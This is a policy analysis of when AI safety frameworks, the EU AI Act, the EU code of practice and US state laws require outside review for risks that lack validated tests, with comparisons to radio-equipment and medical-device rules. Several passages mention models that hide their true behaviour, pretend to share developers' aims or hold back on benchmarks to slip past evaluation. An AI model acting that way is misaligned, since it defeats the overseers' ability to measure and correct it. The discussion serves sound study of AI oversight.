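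Anthropic had a similar problem with its first policy, which called for tests with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. It later disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not predict the margin with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal and rewrote the policy to acknowledge the problem. Both times, the company decided how to proceed when it could not make a measurement that its policy depended on.

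### Anthropic's current conditions for outside review

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic admits in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore replaced most of its fixed safety levels with a requirement for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing.

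A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, the training methods used and the results of its alignment tests. Each of these supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they are largely independent, but a model that could hide its true behaviour might undermine several at once. An outside reviewer could usefully examine how much they overlap.

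Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain such a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to reach the threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times as much. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which has two parts:

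- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

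This comparison requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe once researchers use AI throughout their work. The threshold therefore concerns a risk that is hard to measure, but that difficulty does not trigger a review. Doubt was a reason to treat the model as dangerous under the earlier rule, but the current definition of "highly capable" excludes a model if Anthropic remains unsure about it, because the definition requires the company to reach a conclusion.

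A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The omitted information must be what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) can each find that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

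This second test requires outside review when Anthropic withholds important parts of its reasoning. Any expert can criticise what Anthropic publishes, but a reviewer has to read the withheld parts on the public's behalf. That is a sensible use of outside review, but review would not be mandatory for a fully published report, even if the report relied on evaluations that measure nothing useful.

The Trust's power is broader, because it can request a review for any reason, including poor measurement. According to Anthropic, the Trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers. It can request a public or private review of the whole report or of particular sections, but it is not required to request one.

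### What Anthropic's reviewers can do

Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour. It considers knowledge of how these evaluations can mislead particularly important, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. This part of the policy comes closest to addressing risks that cannot yet be measured well, but it affects who carries out a review rather than when one takes place.

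Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have close personal relationships, such as family ties or a shared home, with anyone at the company. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies like Anthropic. An organisation that earns most of its income from such companies might therefore still qualify, so the standard is looser than requiring reviewers to have no stake in the result.

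Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report first. The company sends it to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the redactions are justified. They can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality, but they cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

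Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on their own schedule, so a review may take place well after a release. The company hopes to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

### Whether Anthropic's trigger has been met

Part of the condition may have been met in November 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment, filed on 10 November, in which the company stated that it had met the threshold for a doubling of progress. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and the general pace of its progress, not on the behaviour of existing models.

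Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, is dated the day before. According to Zinner, Anthropic writes in the card that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The policy requires a review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has announced that the company as a whole has met it. On a literal reading, the November determination does not make Mythos 5.2 a highly capable model, so it does not make a review mandatory. However, a doubling in the pace of progress is not a property of any single model, and the policy does not explain how to decide which model has crossed such a threshold. On a broader reading, the first test is already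 met. The second test cannot be applied until the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, because it depends on what that report leaves out.

An outside evaluator might have reached the first conclusion sooner, but under the policy only Anthropic's own conclusion counts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

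The episode also shows that a company can use a forecast to declare that a threshold has been met, without waiting for a validated test. The threshold therefore depends less on measurement than it first appears, and the company has more room to decide when the consequences apply and to which models.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind tries to deal with uncertainty by acting early. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level, consults internal and external experts as needed, and prepares a response. That version also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and it describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

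An alert threshold helps if a test modestly underestimates a model, but not if the test measures the wrong thing, because the alert depends on the same kind of test.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges drawing its five criteria partly from Meta's document. Meta limited its framework to dangers for which it could identify a threat scenario that testers could simulate, though it did not list measurability separately. A risk that nobody knows how to simulate would fall outside the framework.

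An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' early policies and found that all three companies said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards.

### The developers' reasons and the critics' replies

Developers acknowledge that outsiders can be useful. OpenAI has written that third-party assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It believes that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and which of those cases are adequate. It presents this as a goal for governments and the industry, and does not commit to accepting such decisions now.

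One reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all developers should do. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

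Critics saw this as a retreat. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had previously agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but "dialed back that language" in February. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that, after the November determination, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic replies in the policy that it is still free to pause and would strongly consider doing so in other circumstances. The critics object that this leaves the decision with the company.

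Competition is a better argument against pausing alone than against independent review. Under Anthropic's procedure, a reviewer has 30 days to comment on a report, and the company can keep training and selling its models in the meantime. A rule that required a review whenever measurement was immature would delay Anthropic little if the rule followed the same procedure, but much more if the company had to wait for the reviewer's approval before every release.

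Another reason is that the practice is new. Anthropic points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing reports of this kind, and calls its own approach an experiment. OpenAI is concerned about speed. It now releases models more often, so the *Preparedness Framework* relies on automated tests for every covered model and reserves slower methods, including outside evaluation, for cases that need a closer look. A company that has to review several risks for each of several models a year could quickly run short of qualified reviewers.

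Both companies expanded outside access in late 2026. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the access its chief executive had promised. These arrangements may produce more independent reviews than the frameworks require, but they still depend on the developer's agreement, and the lack of a test for a risk does not trigger them.

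Of the main triggers in the table, only the second and fourth are set off directly by uncertainty about what a model can do. Both lead to stronger safeguards but do not require independent review.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Outside reviewer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Research Categories | A potentially severe risk fails one of the five criteria | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None required | More research and a response specific to the category |
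| OpenAI, practice under uncertainty | OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI | None required; OpenAI may invite testers | Safeguards as though the model had crossed it |
| OpenAI, third-party capability testing | A deployment warrants deeper testing in a Tracked Category | OpenAI | A third party, when available and feasible | More evidence for OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently below a threshold | Anthropic | No independent review required | Stronger safeguards, as with Claude Opus 4 |
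| Anthropic, mandatory review | A Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Anthropic on capability; its executives, board or Trust on redaction | At least one, approved by the Trust | Public comments, with no power to block |
| Anthropic, review on request | The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | The Trust | At least one, approved by the Trust | Public or private comments, with no power to block |
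| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches an alert threshold | Google DeepMind | Experts as needed | Further assessment and a response plan |

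## When do AI laws require an outside assessor?

Under the EU's AI Act, if no agreed European standard exists for a biometric system, such as face recognition, the supplier must have an outside body assess it before sale. The companies' own policies contain no such rule. The rule covers only a small part of the AI market, and suppliers of most other high-risk systems certify themselves whether or not a standard exists. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. In the United States, only Illinois so far requires them to have outside audits.

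### How Article 43 decides who assesses a system

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and sets requirements for them in areas such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two procedures. Under internal control, the supplier checks its own system. Under the other, a notified body examines the supplier's quality management system and technical documentation. Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states have designated to assess products before sale.

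Which procedure applies can depend on two kinds of technical document. If a product follows a harmonised standard, written by Europe's standards organisations, the law presumes that it complies. Common specifications are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt when there is no suitable standard. A supplier of a biometric system works through these steps:

1. If there is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification, the supplier must use a notified body.
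2. If a standard exists but the supplier has applied only part of it or none of it, the supplier must use a notified body. The same is true if common specifications exist and the supplier has not applied them.
3. If the EU has published the standard with a restriction, so that following some part of it does not count as proof of compliance, the supplier must use a notified body for that part.
4. Otherwise, the supplier may choose either procedure.

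The Act lists seven other areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, migration and access to essential services. Suppliers in these areas assess their own compliance ("internal control"), without a notified body.

Suppose two companies each want to launch a product in January 2028. One sells software that identifies people from their faces in video footage, and the other sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

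| Situation | Face-recognition supplier | CV-screening supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No standard or common specification exists | Must use a notified body | Certifies itself |
| A standard exists, but the supplier applies only part of it | Must use a notified body | Certifies itself |
| The supplier applies the whole standard, but its section on accuracy carries a restriction | Must use a notified body for accuracy | Certifies itself |
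| The supplier applies the whole standard, which carries no restriction | Chooses between a notified body and self-certification | Certifies itself |

The CV-screening company may find its risks just as hard to measure. Its software could disadvantage women or older applicants. If no standard exists, the company has to decide what counts as unfair treatment, which data to use for testing and what result to accept, and then judge its own product. Public authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the software before employers start using it.

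If the face-recognition company sells to the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, it cannot choose its assessor, because a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Both companies must repeat the assessment if they substantially modify their products. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

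The rule for biometric systems is close to the automatic trigger under discussion. If no standard exists, outside assessment is compulsory, and the article gives nobody the power to waive it. A supplier can return to self-certification once a standard exists and the supplier has applied it in full.

However, a harmonised standard could describe good management without including any test that measures the risk, and following it would still exempt the supplier from compulsory assessment. Even a well-validated test would not change whether assessment is compulsory until a standard or common specification included it. The advantage of relying on standards is that anyone can check whether one exists, because the EU lists them in its Official Journal. A company and a regulator would find it much harder to agree on whether a test is valid.

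### Why lawmakers limited the rule to biometrics

In the preamble to the Act, lawmakers said it was important to develop outside assessment for high-risk AI but limited it "at least in an initial phase", according to the European Commission's *Recital 125* page. They reasoned that professional certifiers had experience of product safety, while the risks of AI were different in nature. Apart from AI in regulated products, suppliers would therefore generally assess their own systems, with biometrics as the only exception.

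This argument is about the assessors' abilities rather than the danger of the systems, and it has some merit. A certifier who knows how to test electrical equipment may know little about hiring software, and a certificate from an unqualified assessor could give false assurance. But a supplier may be just as inexperienced at measuring discrimination, and it also has a financial interest in the result. The recital gives no reason why certifiers would be better at assessing biometrics than the other uses.

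The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by a delegated act, which does not require a full new law. It must consider how well self-certification prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The lack of a standard is not one of the criteria. The capacity criterion could delay an extension indefinitely, because assessors have little reason to build expertise in CV screening if no supplier has to hire them.

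### How missing standards delayed the rules

The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the EU brought into force an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and set a start of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late standards and guidance and to member states' delays in setting up the responsible authorities. Lawmakers concluded that these delays could raise compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

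If the rules had started on time, suppliers of new face-recognition systems would have had to use a notified body, and CV-screening companies would have had to certify themselves without an agreed method. The missing standards led to a delay instead of independent review, and neither group has to show compliance until December 2027.

Suppliers can keep selling these systems until the EU's delayed rules apply, and the people whose faces and CVs the systems process bear the risk. There was still a practical case for the delay. Member states were also late in setting up the system for conformity assessment, and requiring suppliers to use assessors that did not yet exist could have kept new biometric products off the market.

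A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new start date can keep selling the same type without assessment as long as the design stays unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The Commission had originally proposed a more flexible start date. According to another law firm's account, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules would have taken effect within 6 or 12 months of a Commission decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

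The fixed start date affects when Article 43 requires an outside assessor. If there is still no standard or common specification for biometric systems on 2 December 2027, suppliers of new systems will have to use a notified body. If the start date had depended entirely on the standards, this requirement would rarely have applied, because the rules would have taken effect only once suppliers had a way to certify themselves.

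The Omnibus rewrote Article 43's paragraph on regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, but left the rules for biometrics and the other listed uses unchanged. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers still follow the assessment procedure in the law for their type of product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

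A gap in the AI standards can therefore require an outside assessor for these products too, and EU radio equipment law has the same mechanism. However, the new text adds that manufacturers do not have to choose outside assessment "only because" a product includes high-risk AI as a safety component. The most natural reading of the two provisions together is that including AI does not by itself require an outside assessor, but incomplete standards can. The amended paragraph also lets notified bodies for these products assess the AI inside them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

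When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Omnibus also made the EU's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment the system needs, with several exceptions. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf but is paid directly by the supplier.

### Outside evaluation of the most capable models

Article 43 applies to systems intended for particular uses. For general-purpose models that carry systemic risks, the EU's voluntary code of practice requires outside evaluation by default. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as running their own evaluations (Samwald et al., Appendix 3.5).

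Signatories must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, which includes risks from models that create or improve other AI models
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code requires outside evaluation by default for all four risks, however well anyone can measure them. It goes further than a trigger based on immature measurement, because its requirement would still apply after someone had validated a test. The requirement has two exceptions, and both can weaken it where measurement is poor.

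#### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer that has signed the code does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with the developer judging the risk acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it.

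The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The code allows lightweight benchmarks, meaning tests that are quick to run. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
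- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

The exemption therefore depends on measurement. Suppose a developer's reference model scores 70% on a virology benchmark and its new model scores 68%, which meets the second condition. If the developer elicited the new model's abilities poorly, or the model held back, its true level might be 80%. It would then be more capable than the reference model, and its low score would help exempt it from the outside evaluation that might have revealed this.

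A nearly saturated benchmark causes a similar problem, because both models score almost the same even if the new one is far more capable.

Samwald and colleagues partly guard against such errors by requiring the developer to apply a safety margin for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. This margin is as hard to set as the code's margin for under-elicitation. The first and third conditions help more, because under them the developer cannot ignore other evidence of danger just because the scores are low, although it still judges that evidence itself.

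The exemption is probably most useful for smaller models and minor updates. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was so much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could not plausibly have used the older model as its reference for cyber risk. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

#### No qualified evaluator

The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it can proceed without outside evaluation. It must then consider the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the developer has no rule for how much weight to give that uncertainty.

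To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable arrangements for security and confidentiality. The code's guidance on evaluation teams makes some allowance for new fields, where someone without three years' experience can instead count equivalent study or work in a field with directly transferable knowledge. Even so, developers are most likely to need the exception for risks that few people know how to evaluate, and the tests for those risks are also likely to be the least mature.

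When evaluators do take part, the code gives them fairly strong rights. The developer must provide adequate time, information and computing power, and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without their express permission. But their task is to evaluate the model, which may add little where no valid test exists. Appendix 3.5 does not require them to assess the developer's whole argument for safety.

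#### The precautionary principle and companies' objections

Samwald and colleagues address immature measurement in the code's preamble. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is not a reason to ignore a possible serious harm, especially where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". In practice, developers should consider trends in research and AI adoption when they identify systemic risks. This may lead them to consider a danger earlier, but it adds no outside review.

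Another part of the preamble puts more of the burden of doubt on the developer. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A reassuring result from a weak test would not meet that condition. This affects how carefully developers have to assess a risk, but they can still do the assessment themselves.

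According to the European Commission, xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and is not on the list of signatories. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can propose other ways of showing that they do.

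### What American laws require

No U.S. federal law requires outside review of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these models that focus on public safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

#### Disclosure in California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside assessor, whether or not a risk can be measured. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer with no valid test for a risk can describe its approach and continue to judge the risk itself.

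The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the newer Illinois law, which adds third-party verification. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the disclosure approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

A particular test might soon be obsolete, which is a good reason not to write it into law. It is a weaker reason to oppose independent review, because a law can require a reviewer without specifying the reviewer's methods. Disclosure helps outsiders only if the developer publishes enough for them to judge its reasoning.

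#### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *IL SB0315*. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit requirement applies to a developer that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because these thresholds are only proxies for danger, a small company with a dangerous model would not need an audit, and a large developer would need one even if every risk had a validated test.

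The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of certain duties, including failure to follow their own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones.

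It is less clear how deeply the auditor will examine the risks themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as covering model risks and the measures against them. But DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower statutory wording, "an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the law on safety frameworks.

On the narrower reading, an auditor would check whether the developer has an adequate framework on paper and follows it. Suppose the framework lets the developer rule out a dangerous ability by surveying staff, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. The auditor could find that the developer complied fully, even though the survey provided little evidence about the risk. A more demanding auditor might object that the framework must explain how the developer incorporates industry best practices and national and international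 standards. That objection would be weaker where no accepted practice exists.

The Illinois law also leaves out some risks, such as harmful manipulation. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape control. Because the audits are annual and the law does not make any release wait for the auditor's findings, a developer could release several models between audits.

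#### New laws on who may audit

California passed two further laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. News reports describe them as mainly regulating auditors, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, might suggest that developers must now undergo audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

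SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state agency to open an auditor registry by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. These laws could make reliable auditors easier to find, but neither requires an auditor when a risk cannot be measured.

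The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. The EU postponed its high-risk rules for a similar reason, that standards were unfinished. The concern about conflicting rules is reasonable, particularly for companies that operate in many states. But if lawmakers always wait for standards, companies will continue to judge their own products without an agreed method in the meantime.

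OpenAI, by contrast, supported both measures and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, which would again depend on tests that can detect the relevant capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, partly because he thought it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people used it in high-risk settings.

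Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. In its overview *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process goes as planned.

#### NIST's advice on risks without metrics

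The most direct American guidance on unmeasurable risks is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. It advises organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways of tracking risks that have no metrics yet.

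NIST also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who did not work directly on developing the system, or both. An organisation can therefore use its own staff from another team. The framework is voluntary and NIST is updating it, but the Transparency Coalition says state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding rules. A state could build on the documentation advice by requiring an independent review of every severe risk that a developer lists as unmeasurable, though this would give developers a reason to list as few as possible.

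Of the rules compared here, only Article 43 makes a missing standard a reason to bring in an outside assessor.

| Rule | What triggers outside assessment | What happens if no agreed method exists |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, biometric systems | No standard or common specification, incomplete use of one, or a restriction on a standard | A notified body must assess the system |
| AI Act, other listed uses | Nothing | The supplier certifies itself |
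| AI Act, AI in regulated products | The law for that type of product | The manufacturer may lose the option to certify itself |
| EU code of practice | Default for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | The default still applies, but evaluators may be harder to find |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nothing | The developer explains its own approach |
| Illinois SB 315 | Computing power and annual revenue | The annual audit takes place as usual |
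| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; they regulate auditors | No specific consequence |
| NIST framework | Nothing; it is voluntary | The organisation documents the risk and considers other ways to track it |

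## How do other industries handle risks they cannot yet test for?

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with risks they could not yet test reliably. The EU sends some wireless devices to an outside assessor when no adequate standard exists, much as Article 43 of the AI Act does for biometric systems. The United States puts every new type of medical device into its strictest class until the regulator knows how to control the risks. For decades, a US committee of experts also reviewed gene-therapy trials case by case. International banking rules instead require a bank to hold extra capital if it has too little data about a trading risk, and no reviewer has to examine each risk.

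### Wireless devices without a complete standard

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, from phones to connected toys. It sets requirements for health and safety, electromagnetic interference and efficient use of the radio spectrum, and the European Commission can add others for particular types of product.

Under the directive's consolidated text (EUR-Lex, 2024), a manufacturer may certify its own product against the spectrum requirements and the added requirements only if it has applied harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. If no such standard exists, or the manufacturer has applied only part of one, a notified body must examine the product's design or approve the manufacturer's quality system. The notified body must be independent of the manufacturer and may not do consultancy work that could conflict with its judgement.

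Whether a manufacturer needs independent review does not depend on how severe the harm could be. A manufacturer can certify itself when there is no standard for protecting users' health, but it needs a notified body when there is none for protecting their personal data.

#### Which products lost self-certification

Since 1 August 2025, the added requirements have included cybersecurity, so many connected devices must protect networks, personal data or users' money, depending on what they do. Europe's standards organisations wrote a standard for each aim, known together as EN 18031. In January 2025, the Commission listed all three in the Official Journal with restrictions, which it explained in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025).

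Some of the restrictions depend on the manufacturer's choices. The standards allowed a product to work without a password, and the Commission considered that this failed to address the risk of unauthorised access. For toys and childcare equipment, one standard also accepted types of access control that might not work with parental control. A manufacturer can still certify itself if it avoids these options.

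The restriction on devices that handle money is stricter. These are devices with which users can transfer money, monetary value or virtual currency, according to the UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*. The standard offered several ways to secure software updates, including digital signatures and access control. The European Commission found that none of them was enough on its own for financial assets, and that the criteria for assessing updates did not properly address the risk. Its *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* therefore makes outside assessment mandatory wherever those criteria apply, "regardless of the design of the product".

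The following examples show how the rules work.

| Product | What the manufacturer does | Who assesses its cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Home camera | Applies the standards in full and makes users set a password | The manufacturer may certify itself |
| Home camera | Lets users do without a password | A notified body |
| Connected toy | Leaves out parental control where the standard's access rules apply | A notified body |
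| Wireless payment terminal | Uses any design to which the update criteria apply | A notified body, for protection against fraud |
| Any of these | Uses its own security method instead of the standard | A notified body |

The rule for payment terminals closely resembles the proposed trigger for AI. A public authority found that a published method did not adequately assess a risk, so manufacturers could no longer self-certify affected products for that risk. They could not overrule the finding. The restriction was also narrow, because they can still self-certify a terminal against other requirements for which they have applied a complete standard.

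#### A delay, and an exit that nobody was working on

The cybersecurity requirements were due to apply in August 2024. When the standards organisations asked for at least nine more months, the European Commission postponed the requirements by a year in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023). In the memorandum attached to the draft, it acknowledged that some respondents wanted urgent action against insecure wireless devices and that some laboratories considered themselves ready to test. It replied that complying without standards would be "very cumbersome", whereas manufacturers could certify themselves once standards existed.

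No manufacturer or notified body could waive the trigger, but the Commission could postpone the requirements that would have activated it. EU lawmakers similarly delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026. An automatic trigger can therefore create pressure for delay, especially if it would affect a whole industry on the same day.

By the time the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies were qualified to assess radio cybersecurity. NMi's *The CRA Deadline Is Fixed. Assessment Capacity Isn’t* reports that many manufacturers have had to wait longer because there are so few of these bodies. NMi works in testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in companies booking early.

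A risk returns to self-certification when the Official Journal lists an adequate standard and the manufacturer applies it. This has not happened for payment devices. Amirifar (2025), in *CEN & CENELEC Report to EC EG RE#21*, a presentation by one of the standards organisations, reported that the Commission did not expect further work to fix the restrictions and did not want an amendment. The drafting group had already taken 24 months instead of the planned 14, and was discussing only the correction of obvious mistakes.

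*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) will end these rules on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law on the security of digital products, applies in full. That law has a similar mechanism, in which harmonised standards could free manufacturers of certain important products from compulsory outside assessment, according to the European Commission.

Missing standards also make it harder to approve the assessors, because a notified body that takes over a decision when there is no standard may also lack a standard for proving its own competence. In June 2026, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), officials were proposing other ways to accredit assessors where standards were not yet available.

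### New types of medical device

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as proper labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices can also need special controls, such as particular performance tests. Class III devices normally need premarket approval. This is the most demanding route, and it requires the manufacturer to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

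Many manufacturers of moderate-risk devices avoid that route through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show the FDA that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of device has no such equivalent, so the law automatically puts it in class III, even if its risk is modest.

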